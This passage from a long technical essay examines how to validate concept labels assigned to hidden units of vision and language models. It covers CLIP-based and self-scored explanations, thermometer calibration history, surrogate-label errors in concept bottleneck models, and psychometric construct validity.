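MILAN scores higher than Network Dissection under CLIP but lower under mpnet. The two encoders also differ on whether CLIP-Dissect does better with Broden's words or with the list of 3,000. Both gaps are at most 0.017 by either encoder, and a ranking based on gaps this small depends on the choice of encoder.

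Neither MILAN nor Network Dissection uses CLIP, so the reversal doesn't show that CLIP-based scoring is biased towards CLIP-generated labels. CLIP-Dissect could benefit from such a bias, but it leads under both encoders with every word list. The grading here is also only mildly circular, because ImageNet provides the correct answer and CLIP is used only to measure how similar two phrases are. A hidden unit has no official name, so grading its label requires determining whether the concept is present in each image.

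Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues compared SigLIP with human raters at exactly this task. For each label, they asked people which of 90 images contained the concept, and estimated the correlation between the answers and the unit's activations. One of the five methods, Linear Explanations, chooses its labels using SigLIP's own scores. INVERT uses the dataset's class labels, and MAIA is a language model that can run experiments on the unit. The results for 100 units of a ResNet-50 were as follows, although the SigLIP column averages over more units for most methods:

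| Method | SigLIP alone | People alone | People and SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.211 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.182 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.164 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.131 |

Labels made with SigLIP ranked first even when only people graded them, so self-grading doesn't explain their lead. On a vision transformer, the five methods ranked in the same order under all three ways of grading. Oikarinen and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that SigLIP is a reliable grader.

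The ResNet-50 results are less consistent. People rated Describe-and-Dissect slightly above CLIP-Dissect, and adding SigLIP reversed the order, but the gap was less than one standard error, too small to matter. The disagreement over INVERT was larger. People rated it about two standard errors below Describe-and-Dissect, while SigLIP alone scored it above by a similar amount.

The last column starts with SigLIP's estimate of the probability that the concept is present, then adjusts it using the raters' answers. This raised every score, perhaps partly because people make mistakes too. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that a rater is wrong about 13% of the time. If an ImageNet class appears in 50 of 50,000 photographs, a rater who makes random errors at that rate would correctly mark about 44 of the 50 and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. SigLIP can correct many such errors, and in a test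 with known answers, using its estimates gave the same accuracy for about a fifth of the cost. But that test used only five units with clear concepts such as "lizard", which SigLIP probably recognizes best.

The evidence is mixed on whether the increase also reflects favouritism. On the ResNet-50, INVERT gained the most, although it doesn't use SigLIP. On the vision transformer, Linear Explanations gained the most, with an increase of 0.087 compared with INVERT's 0.044.

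Zaigrajew and colleagues measure the effect of a shared instrument more cleanly. To label a unit, their method, LINE, uses a language model to propose concepts and an image generator to draw them, then picks the concept whose images activate the unit most. They graded these labels with CoSy, which tests the unit on newly generated images, and LINE and CoSy used the same generator. When they gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores fell, though they stayed above those of rival methods. LINE's correlation with SigLIP's scores on real photographs stayed about the same. The labels had evidently not become worse, so part of the original CoSy score came from the shared generator.

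### Language models that explain and score

The same problem arises when one language model labels the parts of another. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced the standard procedure. GPT-4 is given passages that activate a neuron in GPT-2, an older model, and writes a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then uses only this explanation to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each token (a word or part of a word) in a set of passages. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

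GPT-4 both writes the explanations and predicts activations from them, but the actual activations come from GPT-2, so an explanation can fail, and most did. OpenAI found explanations that scored at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. A high score didn't guarantee that an explanation was correct. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger et al., 2023) tested whether neurons respond to all and only the texts that their explanations describe, and found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

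When a model scores its own explanations, the score can hide the model's misuse of a word. Suppose a model applies the word "sarcasm" to every sentence with an exclamation mark, and it gives that label to a neuron that responds to exclamation marks. When the same model uses the label to predict the neuron's activations, it predicts a response to every exclamation mark, so the explanation gets a nearly perfect score. A person who reads "sarcasm" in the ordinary sense would predict the activations badly. A label can fail in this way only if the explainer and the scorer use a word in the same sense and the reader uses it in another. "Snow" has the same problem if CLIP gives it a meaning that includes skis.

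By 2026, researchers mostly explain sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons, and they use simpler tests alongside predicting activations. In detection, a language model uses the explanation to pick out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it classifies whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the explanation. The explainer and the scorer are often different models, but *DECODE* (2026) uses Llama 3.1 70B to write one of three explanations for each feature and to score all three. *DECODE* acknowledges that this may favour Llama's own explanations, but argues that classification tasks leave less room for bias than open-ended judgements of quality. Classification may reduce a preference for a familiar style, but it wouldn't help in the sarcasm example, where the scorer bases every answer on its own use of the word.

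These scores have more basic problems than self-preference. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured their reliability on features from two language models. A feature's activation-prediction score on one random sample of activating passages was essentially unrelated to its score on another sample from the same collection. For the smaller model, the choice of sample accounted for 59% of the variance in these scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Rewording the explanation made little difference. A score that changes this much with the sample can't support a particular label, whoever does the scoring.

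In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested how well a simple rule could score without the explanation, using fuzzing data from Neuronpedia, a public site that collects explained features. The software that prepares these tests marks an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature is inactive and 1.9 where it is active. A rule that only counts marked tokens, when given the number marked in inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the explanations. Without that number, a counting rule still reached 0.902 on new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

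A fuzzing score of 0.838 by itself is therefore not evidence for an explanation. But the language models hadn't necessarily exploited the marks. When Chen gave active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, no better than guessing, while a Llama model's score fell by only 0.001. Chen also did not find that published rankings of features were wrong.

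### Is all measurement circular?

One defence of borrowed labels is that every measurement has to start from an untested assumption. Thermometers are the best-known example. We can't see temperature, so we infer it from something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury. This requires a law that connects height with temperature, but testing the law would require a thermometer that already works. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, according to NYU's notes on his book *Inventing Temperature*. The problem had practical consequences, because thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer 26.

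One early solution was to mix equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees and choose the thermometer that read closest to 50. But this assumes that each extra degree takes the same amount of heat, which was also in dispute. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another.

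Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 354.0 and another, made of a different glass, read 360.5. Air thermometers passed it when Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities. In the readings Chang reproduces, the two differed by at most 0.3 degrees up to about 340 degrees.

Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer to measure the temperature of a small amount of air in its thin tubes. Chang argues that this was legitimate. Errors there could have only a small effect on the result, and the test still compared the final readings, which could have disagreed.

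We could adapt Regnault's test to labels by labeling the same unit with several separately trained CLIP models and rejecting the label if they disagree. This takes little effort and can expose some bad labels. But agreement would only show that the labels are consistent, not that they are correct. All air thermometers could have shared the same distortion, and all CLIP models may confuse skis with snow. Chang makes a similar point about the instruments that potters and chemists used for furnaces too hot for ordinary thermometers. NYU's notes quote his view that each rival standard was poorly established and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other".

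Borrowed labels are easier to check than the comparison with thermometers suggests. Regnault had no independent way of knowing the temperature, but people can check the label "snow" by looking at the picture. The need to start somewhere can excuse a circle only when there is no outside standard.

The sociologist Harry Collins described a harder case, which he called the experimenters' regress. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, and others built detectors and found nothing. To know who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors worked. But a working detector was one that gave the right result, and nobody knew whether the right result was to find waves. Collins concluded that the experiments alone couldn't settle the dispute.

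The physicist and historian Allan Franklin replied that calibration helped to settle the dispute. Physicists sent artificial pulses of known strength into the detectors, and Weber's way of analysing the data was worse at finding them than his critics' method. Weber objected that real gravitational waves might look different from the pulses, and calibration always depends on the known signal resembling the unknown one.

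Hidden units present the same difficulty, because a good labelling method is one that gives the right labels, and we don't know the right labels. Output units, whose names are known, serve as the artificial pulses. They are a poor substitute, since CLIP-Dissect and SIEVE label them about equally well but still differ widely on hidden units. A better calibration would be to plant a known feature in a network's training images, as Kondapaneni and colleagues did with their pink square, confirm that a hidden unit responds to it, and then check whether the labelling method names it correctly.

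### Could the result have counted against the label?

Regnault's test was informative because a thermometer could fail it, and mercury thermometers did. This suggests that the circle is harmless for labels if the procedure could have returned a result that counted against the label. Choosing the best word from a list doesn't meet this condition, because some word always ranks first. Using CLIP to check a label that CLIP chose from the same images doesn't meet it either.

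The criterion has to apply to a particular mistake, since a test can expose one mistake and miss another. Suppose the ski unit is labeled "snow". Repeating the match on new photographs could show that the label fit the first set by chance, but it wouldn't show that the unit responds to skis, because CLIP would also give the new ski pictures high scores for "snow". SigLIP could expose that mistake only if skis don't raise its own score for "snow". Showing the network a snowy field without skis would expose it, provided that a person, not CLIP, confirms what the picture contains.

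Human graders don't automatically meet the criterion either. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng give the example of a unit that responds to dogs and cats but not to other animals. If raters see only the images that activate the unit, they will accept "animal" as readily as "pet", because every image shows an animal. Their honest answers can't count against the broader label, even though the raters are independent of CLIP.

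Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned this into two checks for any measure of label quality. The first randomly deletes half of a correct concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds labels, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. The usual rating of top images failed, as did both of CoSy's measures.

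For explanations of language-model features, Chen writes the criterion as a pair of inequalities. Let $s(e)$ be the score with the real explanation, $s(\tilde e)$ the score with an explanation that belongs to a different feature, and $S$ the best score that any of a chosen set of rules can reach without an explanation. The score is evidence for the explanation only if

$$s(e)>S\quad\text{and}\quad s(\tilde e)\le S$$

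Chen tested this on passages cut at random points, so that a token's position no longer revealed the answer. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Its predicted activations correlated with the real ones at 0.331 when it had the right explanation and at 0.013 when it had a shuffled one. For an open Llama model with eight billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. Rules based only on a token's position scored close to zero. Both models' predictions therefore depended on the content of the explanation. The same control is easy to run on vision models by swapping labels between units.

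These inequalities show that the scorer's results depend on the explanation, but they don't rule out a mistake that the explainer and scorer share. In the sarcasm example, the real explanation would score well and a shuffled one badly, so the label would pass. To rule out that mistake, we need a scorer that uses the word the way the reader does.

Passing a test is stronger evidence for a label when wrong labels pass less often. Suppose half of all labels are right and right labels pass a given test 90% of the time. If wrong labels pass 30% of the time, 75% of the labels that pass are right. If the grader shares many of CLIP's mistakes, so that wrong labels pass 70% of the time, only 56% of the labels that pass are right. If wrong labels pass as often as right ones, the figure stays at 50%, and passing is no evidence that a label is right.

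## How the reference model's mistakes enter the label

A match with CLIP is weaker evidence about a unit when CLIP's mistakes follow a pattern, because such mistakes can make the wrong label fit best. Mistakes scattered at random over the pictures, like an annotator's slips, do surprisingly little damage.

### CLIP as a detector of concepts

If CLIP detected beaks, its score for "beak" would be higher for a woodpecker with a visible beak than for one with its head turned away. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this for 29 combinations of a part, a class that has the part and a class that lacks it. For example, they paired "tail" with tiger cats and gondolas, and "long pointed beak" with red-headed woodpeckers and bay-breasted warblers. They were looking for what they call concept hallucination, which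 is judging from context whether something is present or absent.

For each combination, they compared CLIP's average score for the part across three groups of pictures. They used ImageNet, the bird photographs of CUB, and MonumAI, a collection of pictures of monuments with architectural elements such as pointed arches.

| Images | Right class, part visible | Right class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
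|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is how often pictures without the part scored higher, on average, than pictures of the same class that had it. Random guessing would give 0.50.

Whether a part was visible changed the average score by less than 0.2, while scores within a group typically varied by about 2. Changing the class lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.4. CLIP's score for a part therefore mainly reflects what kind of thing is in the picture.

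A unit labelled "long pointed beak" could therefore respond to woodpeckers in general, just as the earlier unit labelled "snow" responded to skis.

The test has two weaknesses that could make CLIP look worse than it is. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that the pictures without the part include many more close-ups, which can raise the score. On CUB, another model, Grounding DINO, determined which parts were visible by drawing boxes around whatever matched a phrase. Whenever it missed a visible beak, the picture went into the wrong group and narrowed the gap. So CLIP may be able to recognize beaks after all. But probing sets also consist of ordinary photographs with uneven framing, so the score would be just as unreliable there.

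The researchers also tried to repair the score. They used a version of CLIP whose image network is a vision transformer. CLIP's score is then roughly a sum of contributions from each tile of the image through each attention head (a component that passes information between tiles). Their method, CHILI, gives more weight to heads whose contributions overlap with outlines of the concept, then sums the weighted contributions.

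CHILI helps a little. For pictures of the right class, the AUROC for telling whether the part is visible rose from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI, from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. Even the best of these is not far above chance (0.5). CHILI also needs outlines of the concepts, the kind of annotation that CLIP was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Why random errors cancel and systematic errors don't

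*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) identifies which errors in surrogate labels do harm. It studies bottleneck models in which a linear layer learns to predict the concept labels from the activations of a trained, frozen network.

Take the concept "boat". Let $f_j(x)$ be the activation of unit $j$ on image $x$, and let $c^*(x)$ be the true label, 1 if there is a boat and 0 if not. The surrogate label from the reference model is $\tilde c(x)$, and the linear layer's prediction is $\hat c(x)$. With the standard losses, the gradient for the weight on unit $j$ is proportional to the average of the prediction error times the activation:

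$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat c(x)-\tilde c(x))\,f_j(x)\bigr]$$

Training on surrogate labels ends when this average is zero for every unit. To find out whether the layer has learned the true concept, we keep the same weights and ask what the gradient would be with the true labels. Adding and subtracting $\tilde c(x)$ splits it into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat c-c^*)f_j\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat c-\tilde c)f_j\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tilde c-c^*)f_j\bigr]$$

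Training has already brought the first part to zero, so only the average product of the surrogate error and the activation remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\,f_j(x)\bigr]$$

If this is zero for every unit, training on the true labels would have led to the same weights. It is zero when the surrogate labels are correct, and also when their errors are unrelated to the activations, because positive and negative products then cancel.

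Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a reference model that predicts "boat" wherever there is water. It wrongly predicts "boat" on empty lakes, where the network's water units are also active, so the products of error and activation don't cancel. Training on the true labels would lower the weight on water, but training on the surrogate labels does not.

We can put made-up numbers on this. Suppose the target network has one unit for boat shapes and one for water, each equal to 1 or 0. One labeller answers "boat" exactly when there is water. Another knows the right answer but flips 30% of the labels at random. On these 100 pictures, both get 30 labels wrong:

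| Picture | Number | True label | Learned score, water labeller | Learned score, random labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Empty lake | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Boat on a trailer | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Street | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The layer trained on the water labeller's labels has learned "water", while the layer trained on the random labeller's labels still separates every picture with a boat from every picture without one. Random flips don't strictly satisfy the condition above. A flip can only lower a 1 or raise a 0, so the errors are negatively correlated with the concept and pull the scores towards the middle. But the errors don't depend on water, so the layer still ranks the pictures correctly, and a cut-off of 0.5 still classifies them correctly.

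The same reasoning applies when we label a single unit by matching. If $q$ is the unit's activation, then

$$\mathrm{cov}(q,\tilde c)=\mathrm{cov}(q,c^*)+\mathrm{cov}(q,\tilde c-c^*)$$

The last term is the credit a unit gets for sharing the reference model's mistakes. The earlier bound on two correlations describes the worst this can do, and the term itself shows what it does for a particular unit. Here are the correlations between the two units and the labels for "boat" in the example:

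| Labels for "boat" | Boat unit | Water unit |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Random errors | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Water labeller | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Random errors in the "boat" label shrink the boat unit's and the water unit's correlations with it by the same factor, so the boat unit's correlation remains higher. With the water labeller, the water unit matches the "boat" label perfectly. The boat unit's correlation is nearly the same under both labellers, so we can't tell from its size alone which kind of error the labeller makes.

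Linear translations have this problem too, since each phrase's direction comes from a regression on CLIP's scores. Collecting more pictures would average out random errors in those scores, but the regression would reproduce the systematic errors more precisely.

Systematic errors are likely because concepts tend to occur together. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that in bird photographs, a black crown usually comes with a black throat and black underparts. A reference model that infers one of these features from another will be right most of the time, but it will consistently mislabel the unusual birds that have only some of them.

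### A test with known concepts

To measure a surrogate's errors, we need to know which concepts each picture contains. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a dataset introduced in *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024). A program draws simple objects with a chosen shape, colour and texture, so the true concepts are known. Each combination of concepts has its own class, which means a network must represent all the concepts to classify accurately.

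Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a small network on pictures with several objects and froze it. They then built bottleneck models that sort pictures of a single object, such as a red striped square, into 36 classes. The concept labels came from four sources: the true labels with 25% random noise, CLIP, the newer vision model DINOv3, and Grounding DINO.

| Source of labels | Agreement with training labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Oracle accuracy |
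|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% random noise | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The layer trained on noisy labels agreed with only 75% of those labels but with 98% of the true ones, so it was more accurate than the labels it was trained on. The layer trained on CLIP's labels agreed with 79% of those labels but with only 56% of the true ones, as we would expect if CLIP's errors follow a pattern that the layer can learn.

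Task accuracy doesn't reveal any of this, because the final classifier adapts to whatever the concept scores contain. If the score named "red" rises for circles, the classifier learns to treat "red" as evidence of a circle. The researchers therefore replaced the learned classifier with an oracle classifier, which applies a fixed rule that would be right if every score measured the concept it is named after. It classifies a picture with high scores for "red", "striped" and "square" as a red striped square. Any loss of accuracy then comes from a mismatch between the names and the scores.

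With Grounding DINO's labels, classification accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.04, close to the 0.03 expected from guessing. Concept accuracy was still 0.85, which is possible because most concepts are absent from any given picture. If the 36 classes cover every combination of shape, colour and texture, each picture shows three concepts out of at least ten. A model that always answered "no" would then be right at least 70% of the time without distinguishing any classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present.

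The low concept accuracies for CLIP and DINOv3 also need careful interpretation. They are lower than always answering "no" would achieve, probably in part because the scores fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. Oracle accuracy seems less sensitive to this problem. In another experiment, a layer trained on correct labels from pictures with several objects reached a concept accuracy of only 0.70 but an oracle accuracy of 0.99. The oracle results are therefore better evidence that CLIP's labels did harm, and they show that DINOv3's labels did much less harm than its concept accuracy suggests.

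Correct labels don't guarantee a good result either. A layer trained on correctly labelled abstract patterns got 98% of concepts right on similar patterns but 77% on the single-object pictures, where its oracle accuracy was 0.21. We can detect this problem without concept labels by training a classifier on the network's activations to tell the two sets of pictures apart. On Elements, the more easily the classifier separated the two sets, the more errors the concept layer made when moved from one to the other (correlation above 0.9).

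### Why meaningless concepts can classify well

Schmalwasser and colleagues also replaced the concepts with random projections and trained only the final classifier. Each projection was a randomly weighted sum of the network's activations, so it had no meaning.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the original network. Bottlenecks with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random concepts, whether the names came from Broden, from a database of everyday knowledge, or from the language model GPT-3. The same pattern held on three other image datasets.

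A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and we compute two arbitrary mixtures:

$$c_1=2a_1+a_2,\qquad c_2=a_1-a_2$$

We could name $c_1$ "wheels" and $c_2$ "feathers" and still recover the original activations, since $a_1=(c_1+c_2)/3$ and $a_2=(c_1-2c_2)/3$. A classifier's weights can include this calculation, so it can make the same predictions as before.

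If the activations vary along only $m$ independent directions, $m$ random mixtures are almost certainly enough to recover them, however many activations there are. Real activations probably lie near a curved surface with few dimensions. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of random mixtures needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, but only logarithmically with the number of activations. Undoing the mixture may then take a non-linear classifier.

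This is why the accuracy of Text-to-Concept's bottleneck model was such weak evidence about whether its 28 scores measured the concepts they were named for. For the same reason, CHILI's small loss of task accuracy, at most 0.75 percentage points, is no evidence about whether the repaired scores measure their named concepts any better. But the random mixtures rely on a trained network's activations, so the result doesn't show what an untrained network would achieve.

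The oracle classifier would expose random concepts, because their names carry no information. But it needs a known rule connecting concepts to classes. Elements has one by design, but nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a ski resort from snow, trees and houses.

### Measuring how systematic the errors are

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring the size of the errors in surrogate labels and the correlation between those errors and each of the network's activations. The labels do harm when the errors are both large and correlated with the activations.

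They suggest ranking imperfect reference models by the average correlation, ignoring its sign, where lower is better. On Elements it was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so this criterion favours Grounding DINO. But the oracle accuracies were 0.04, 0.54 and 0.78 respectively, which gives the reverse order. The three correlations are also too close together to be a strong basis for choosing a model.

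The average correlation between a network's units and the labeller's error can be small even when the error is completely systematic. Suppose a labeller always answers "no". Its error is then exactly the negative of the true concept, which removes the concept from the labels. But if the network spreads the concept thinly over hundreds of units, each unit's correlation with the error will be small, and so will the average.

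A better check would be to predict the error from all the activations together. With least squares, the weights fitted to the surrogate labels equal the weights fitted to the true labels plus the weights fitted to the error. The surrogate labels therefore change the concept score by exactly the predictable part of the error. In the boat example, this part adds the water activation to the score and subtracts the boat activation.

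Either way, computing the error requires true labels for at least a sample of pictures. The measures can help us choose a reference model or find where it fails, but they can't replace human annotation.

The geometric measure, which is the cosine between each learned concept direction and a direction trained on true labels, is less useful. It averaged 0.02 for the layer trained with random noise, even though that layer got 98% of concepts right, and between 0.02 and 0.05 for the three reference models. We therefore can't conclude from a low cosine in this experiment that a concept layer is wrong.

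### From drawn shapes to photographs

Geometric shapes on a white background look very different from the pictures that CLIP and Grounding DINO learned from. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failures to this difference. The figures from Elements show what systematic errors can do, but we shouldn't expect errors of the same size on photographs.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared model-made labels with existing annotations. On computer-rendered 3D objects, CLIP's labels had an average precision (the share of positive labels that are right) of 0.32 and a recall (the share of true cases found) of 0.30. On photographs of celebrities, its precision was 0.58 and its recall 0.65. Grounding DINO's precision was only 0.18 on the 3D objects but 0.97 on CUB's bird photographs, where its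 recall was 0.90. We evidently can't infer much about a reference model's reliability in one domain from its reliability in another.

In the same study, LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, had a precision of 0.92 on birds. But the prompt gave LLaVA the name of the class before asking whether a concept was present, so it could have based some answers on the species name rather than the picture.

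Using photographs doesn't remove systematic errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues examined 50 of CUB's bird attributes and found that the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO were all significantly correlated with the target network's activations.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, tested whether a few human labels can correct such errors. Their method keeps CLIP's image embeddings but stops using its text network to decide which concepts are present. Experts annotate 340 pictures, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the concepts in a new picture from annotated pictures with similar embeddings. These are the average AUROCs for concepts:

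| Source of concept scores | Birds | Faces | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's image-text similarity | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| A layer trained on CLIP's similarities | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| A layer trained on Grounding DINO's labels | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| CLIP's image embeddings with 340 annotated pictures | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

For skin lesions, where the concepts are seven lesion types, neither reference model's labels were much better than guessing. With human annotations, the AUROC rose to 0.88 using the same image embeddings, so much of CLIP's error on these images seems to come from matching images to words rather than from missing information in the embeddings.

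The face results also show that a classifier can perform well on photographs even when its concept layer detects the concepts poorly. The layer trained on CLIP's similarities had a concept AUROC of 0.68, but the classifier built on it predicted the celebrities' gender with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.99.

The high figures for birds don't show that hallucination has stopped. A bird's species largely determines its attributes, so a model that recognised only the species could score well on nearly all of them. Kazmierczak and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing pictures of the same species with and without a visible part. To find out whether the 340 annotations teach the model to detect beaks, we would have to compute the AUROC within each species, using human labels for whether the beak is visible.

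## Convergent and discriminant validity, and the table that tests them

A score can agree fairly well with the concept it is named after and still mostly follow something else, as CLIP's score for "beak" follows the kind of bird. Psychologists had the same problem with questionnaires: one called an anxiety test may measure ambition, and nobody can look inside a person to check. In the 1950s they developed a theory of what evidence is needed to show that a test measures what it is named after, and a table of correlations that can show when it doesn't.

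### Construct validity

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare it with a criterion, an outcome we already trust. For example, an employer can check whether a test with wooden blocks predicts how well people do a job. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked what to do when no criterion can be trusted this way. Suppose we suspect that patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and we use a psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity as the criterion. The psychiatrist may have rated one patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, so the ratings may be no more valid than the test.

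Cronbach and Meehl use the word "construct" for the attribute that a test is supposed to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which the test captures that attribute. A construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it with other constructs and with things we can observe. We test an interpretation by deriving predictions from this network and checking them.

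Their example is a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the test measures proneness to anxiety, it should also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, and patients with anxiety should score high. But if it measures academic ambition, it should correlate with social class and career aims. If it doesn't correlate with those, ambition becomes a less plausible explanation, so a correlation near zero can support an interpretation as much as a high one can.

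Labeling a unit "boat" implies predictions of this kind. The unit should respond to a boat on a trailer and to a drawing of a boat, but not to an empty lake. When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl see three possible explanations: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of it. If the unit doesn't respond to the drawing, the label may be wrong, the network may have learned only what boats look like in photographs, or the drawing may be too crude. A researcher could defend almost any label by choosing among these explanations afterwards, so Cronbach and Meehl require new data for every revised interpretation.

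They also think "is this test valid?" is too coarse a question, and ask instead how much of the variation in the scores comes from the construct. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic. Then at least 16% of the reliable variance (0.40 squared) is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity is 36% (0.60 squared). The true share is probably between 36% and 84%.

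People can see boats, so annotators' marks are close to a trustworthy criterion for CLIP's "boat" score. For "crowded" or "elegant", annotators are in much the same position as the psychiatrist. A hidden unit has no trustworthy criterion, so its label always needs the indirect evidence that Cronbach and Meehl describe.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this programme into a procedure. Every score combines a trait, such as honesty, with a method of measuring it, such as ratings by classmates. Two scores can correlate because they share a trait or because they share a method. To separate these explanations, we need at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of all the correlations between these scores.

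One of their examples uses data on schoolchildren that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children's reputations evidently strongly influenced all the ratings, so the higher correlation may not show that courteous children are honest. This is an example of shared-method variance, which is agreement that comes from a common method rather than a common trait.

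The same table works for concept scores if we change what plays each part:

| Part of the matrix | In psychology | When labelling units |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Honesty | The concept "boat" |
| Method | Ratings by classmates | A source of concept scores, such as CLIP or human annotators |
| Case | A pupil | An image |

We add the unit's activations to the table as an extra row, since the unit is neither a trait nor a method. This row shows which concept the activations follow according to each source.

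Campbell and Fiske give four criteria. In terms of concepts and sources, they are:

1. Scores for the same concept from different sources correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. This correlation is higher than the correlation of either score with the other source's score for a different concept.
3. It is also higher than the correlations between different concepts within a single source.
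4. The concepts have the same pattern of correlations with one another, whichever sources the scores come from.

Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity. The others concern discriminant validity, which is how well a measure distinguishes its concept from others.

A test can fail validation because it correlates too highly with tests of something else. In 1936, R. L. Thorndike studied a test of social intelligence alongside a test of general mental alertness. Three parts of the social intelligence test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with differently constructed parts of the alertness test at 0.29 to 0.40. Campbell and Fiske conclude that these data do not support social intelligence as a separate ability.

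Discriminant validity is relative to the concepts in the table. Campbell and Fiske point out that we can never show that a trait differs from all others, and that easy comparisons prove little. It is easy to separate social poise from an interest in art, but more important to separate it from leadership. Similarly, a table that tests "boat" should include "water" and "harbour" rather than "violin".

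The choice of images also affects the result. Campbell and Fiske warn that correlations shrink when the cases vary little on a trait, and that the table is especially hard to interpret when some traits' correlations shrink more than others'. A table based only on the images that most activate a unit would have this problem. So would a table based on a probing set in which half the pictures contain water but hardly any contain a boat.

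The criteria set no minimum size for the difference between two correlations. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) list this as a weakness of the original method, along with its use of raw correlations, which mix real relationships with measurement error. They instead measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators, use these to estimate correlations free of measurement error, and test each criterion statistically. For CLIP, differently worded prompts could serve as the indicators.

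### The reliability of a score that never changes

Reliability is the consistency of a measure when we repeat it. Classical test theory treats an observed score $X$ as the sum of a true score $T$ and a random error $E$ that is unrelated to $T$. The reliability is the share of the variance in $X$ that comes from the true score:

$$\rho_X=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

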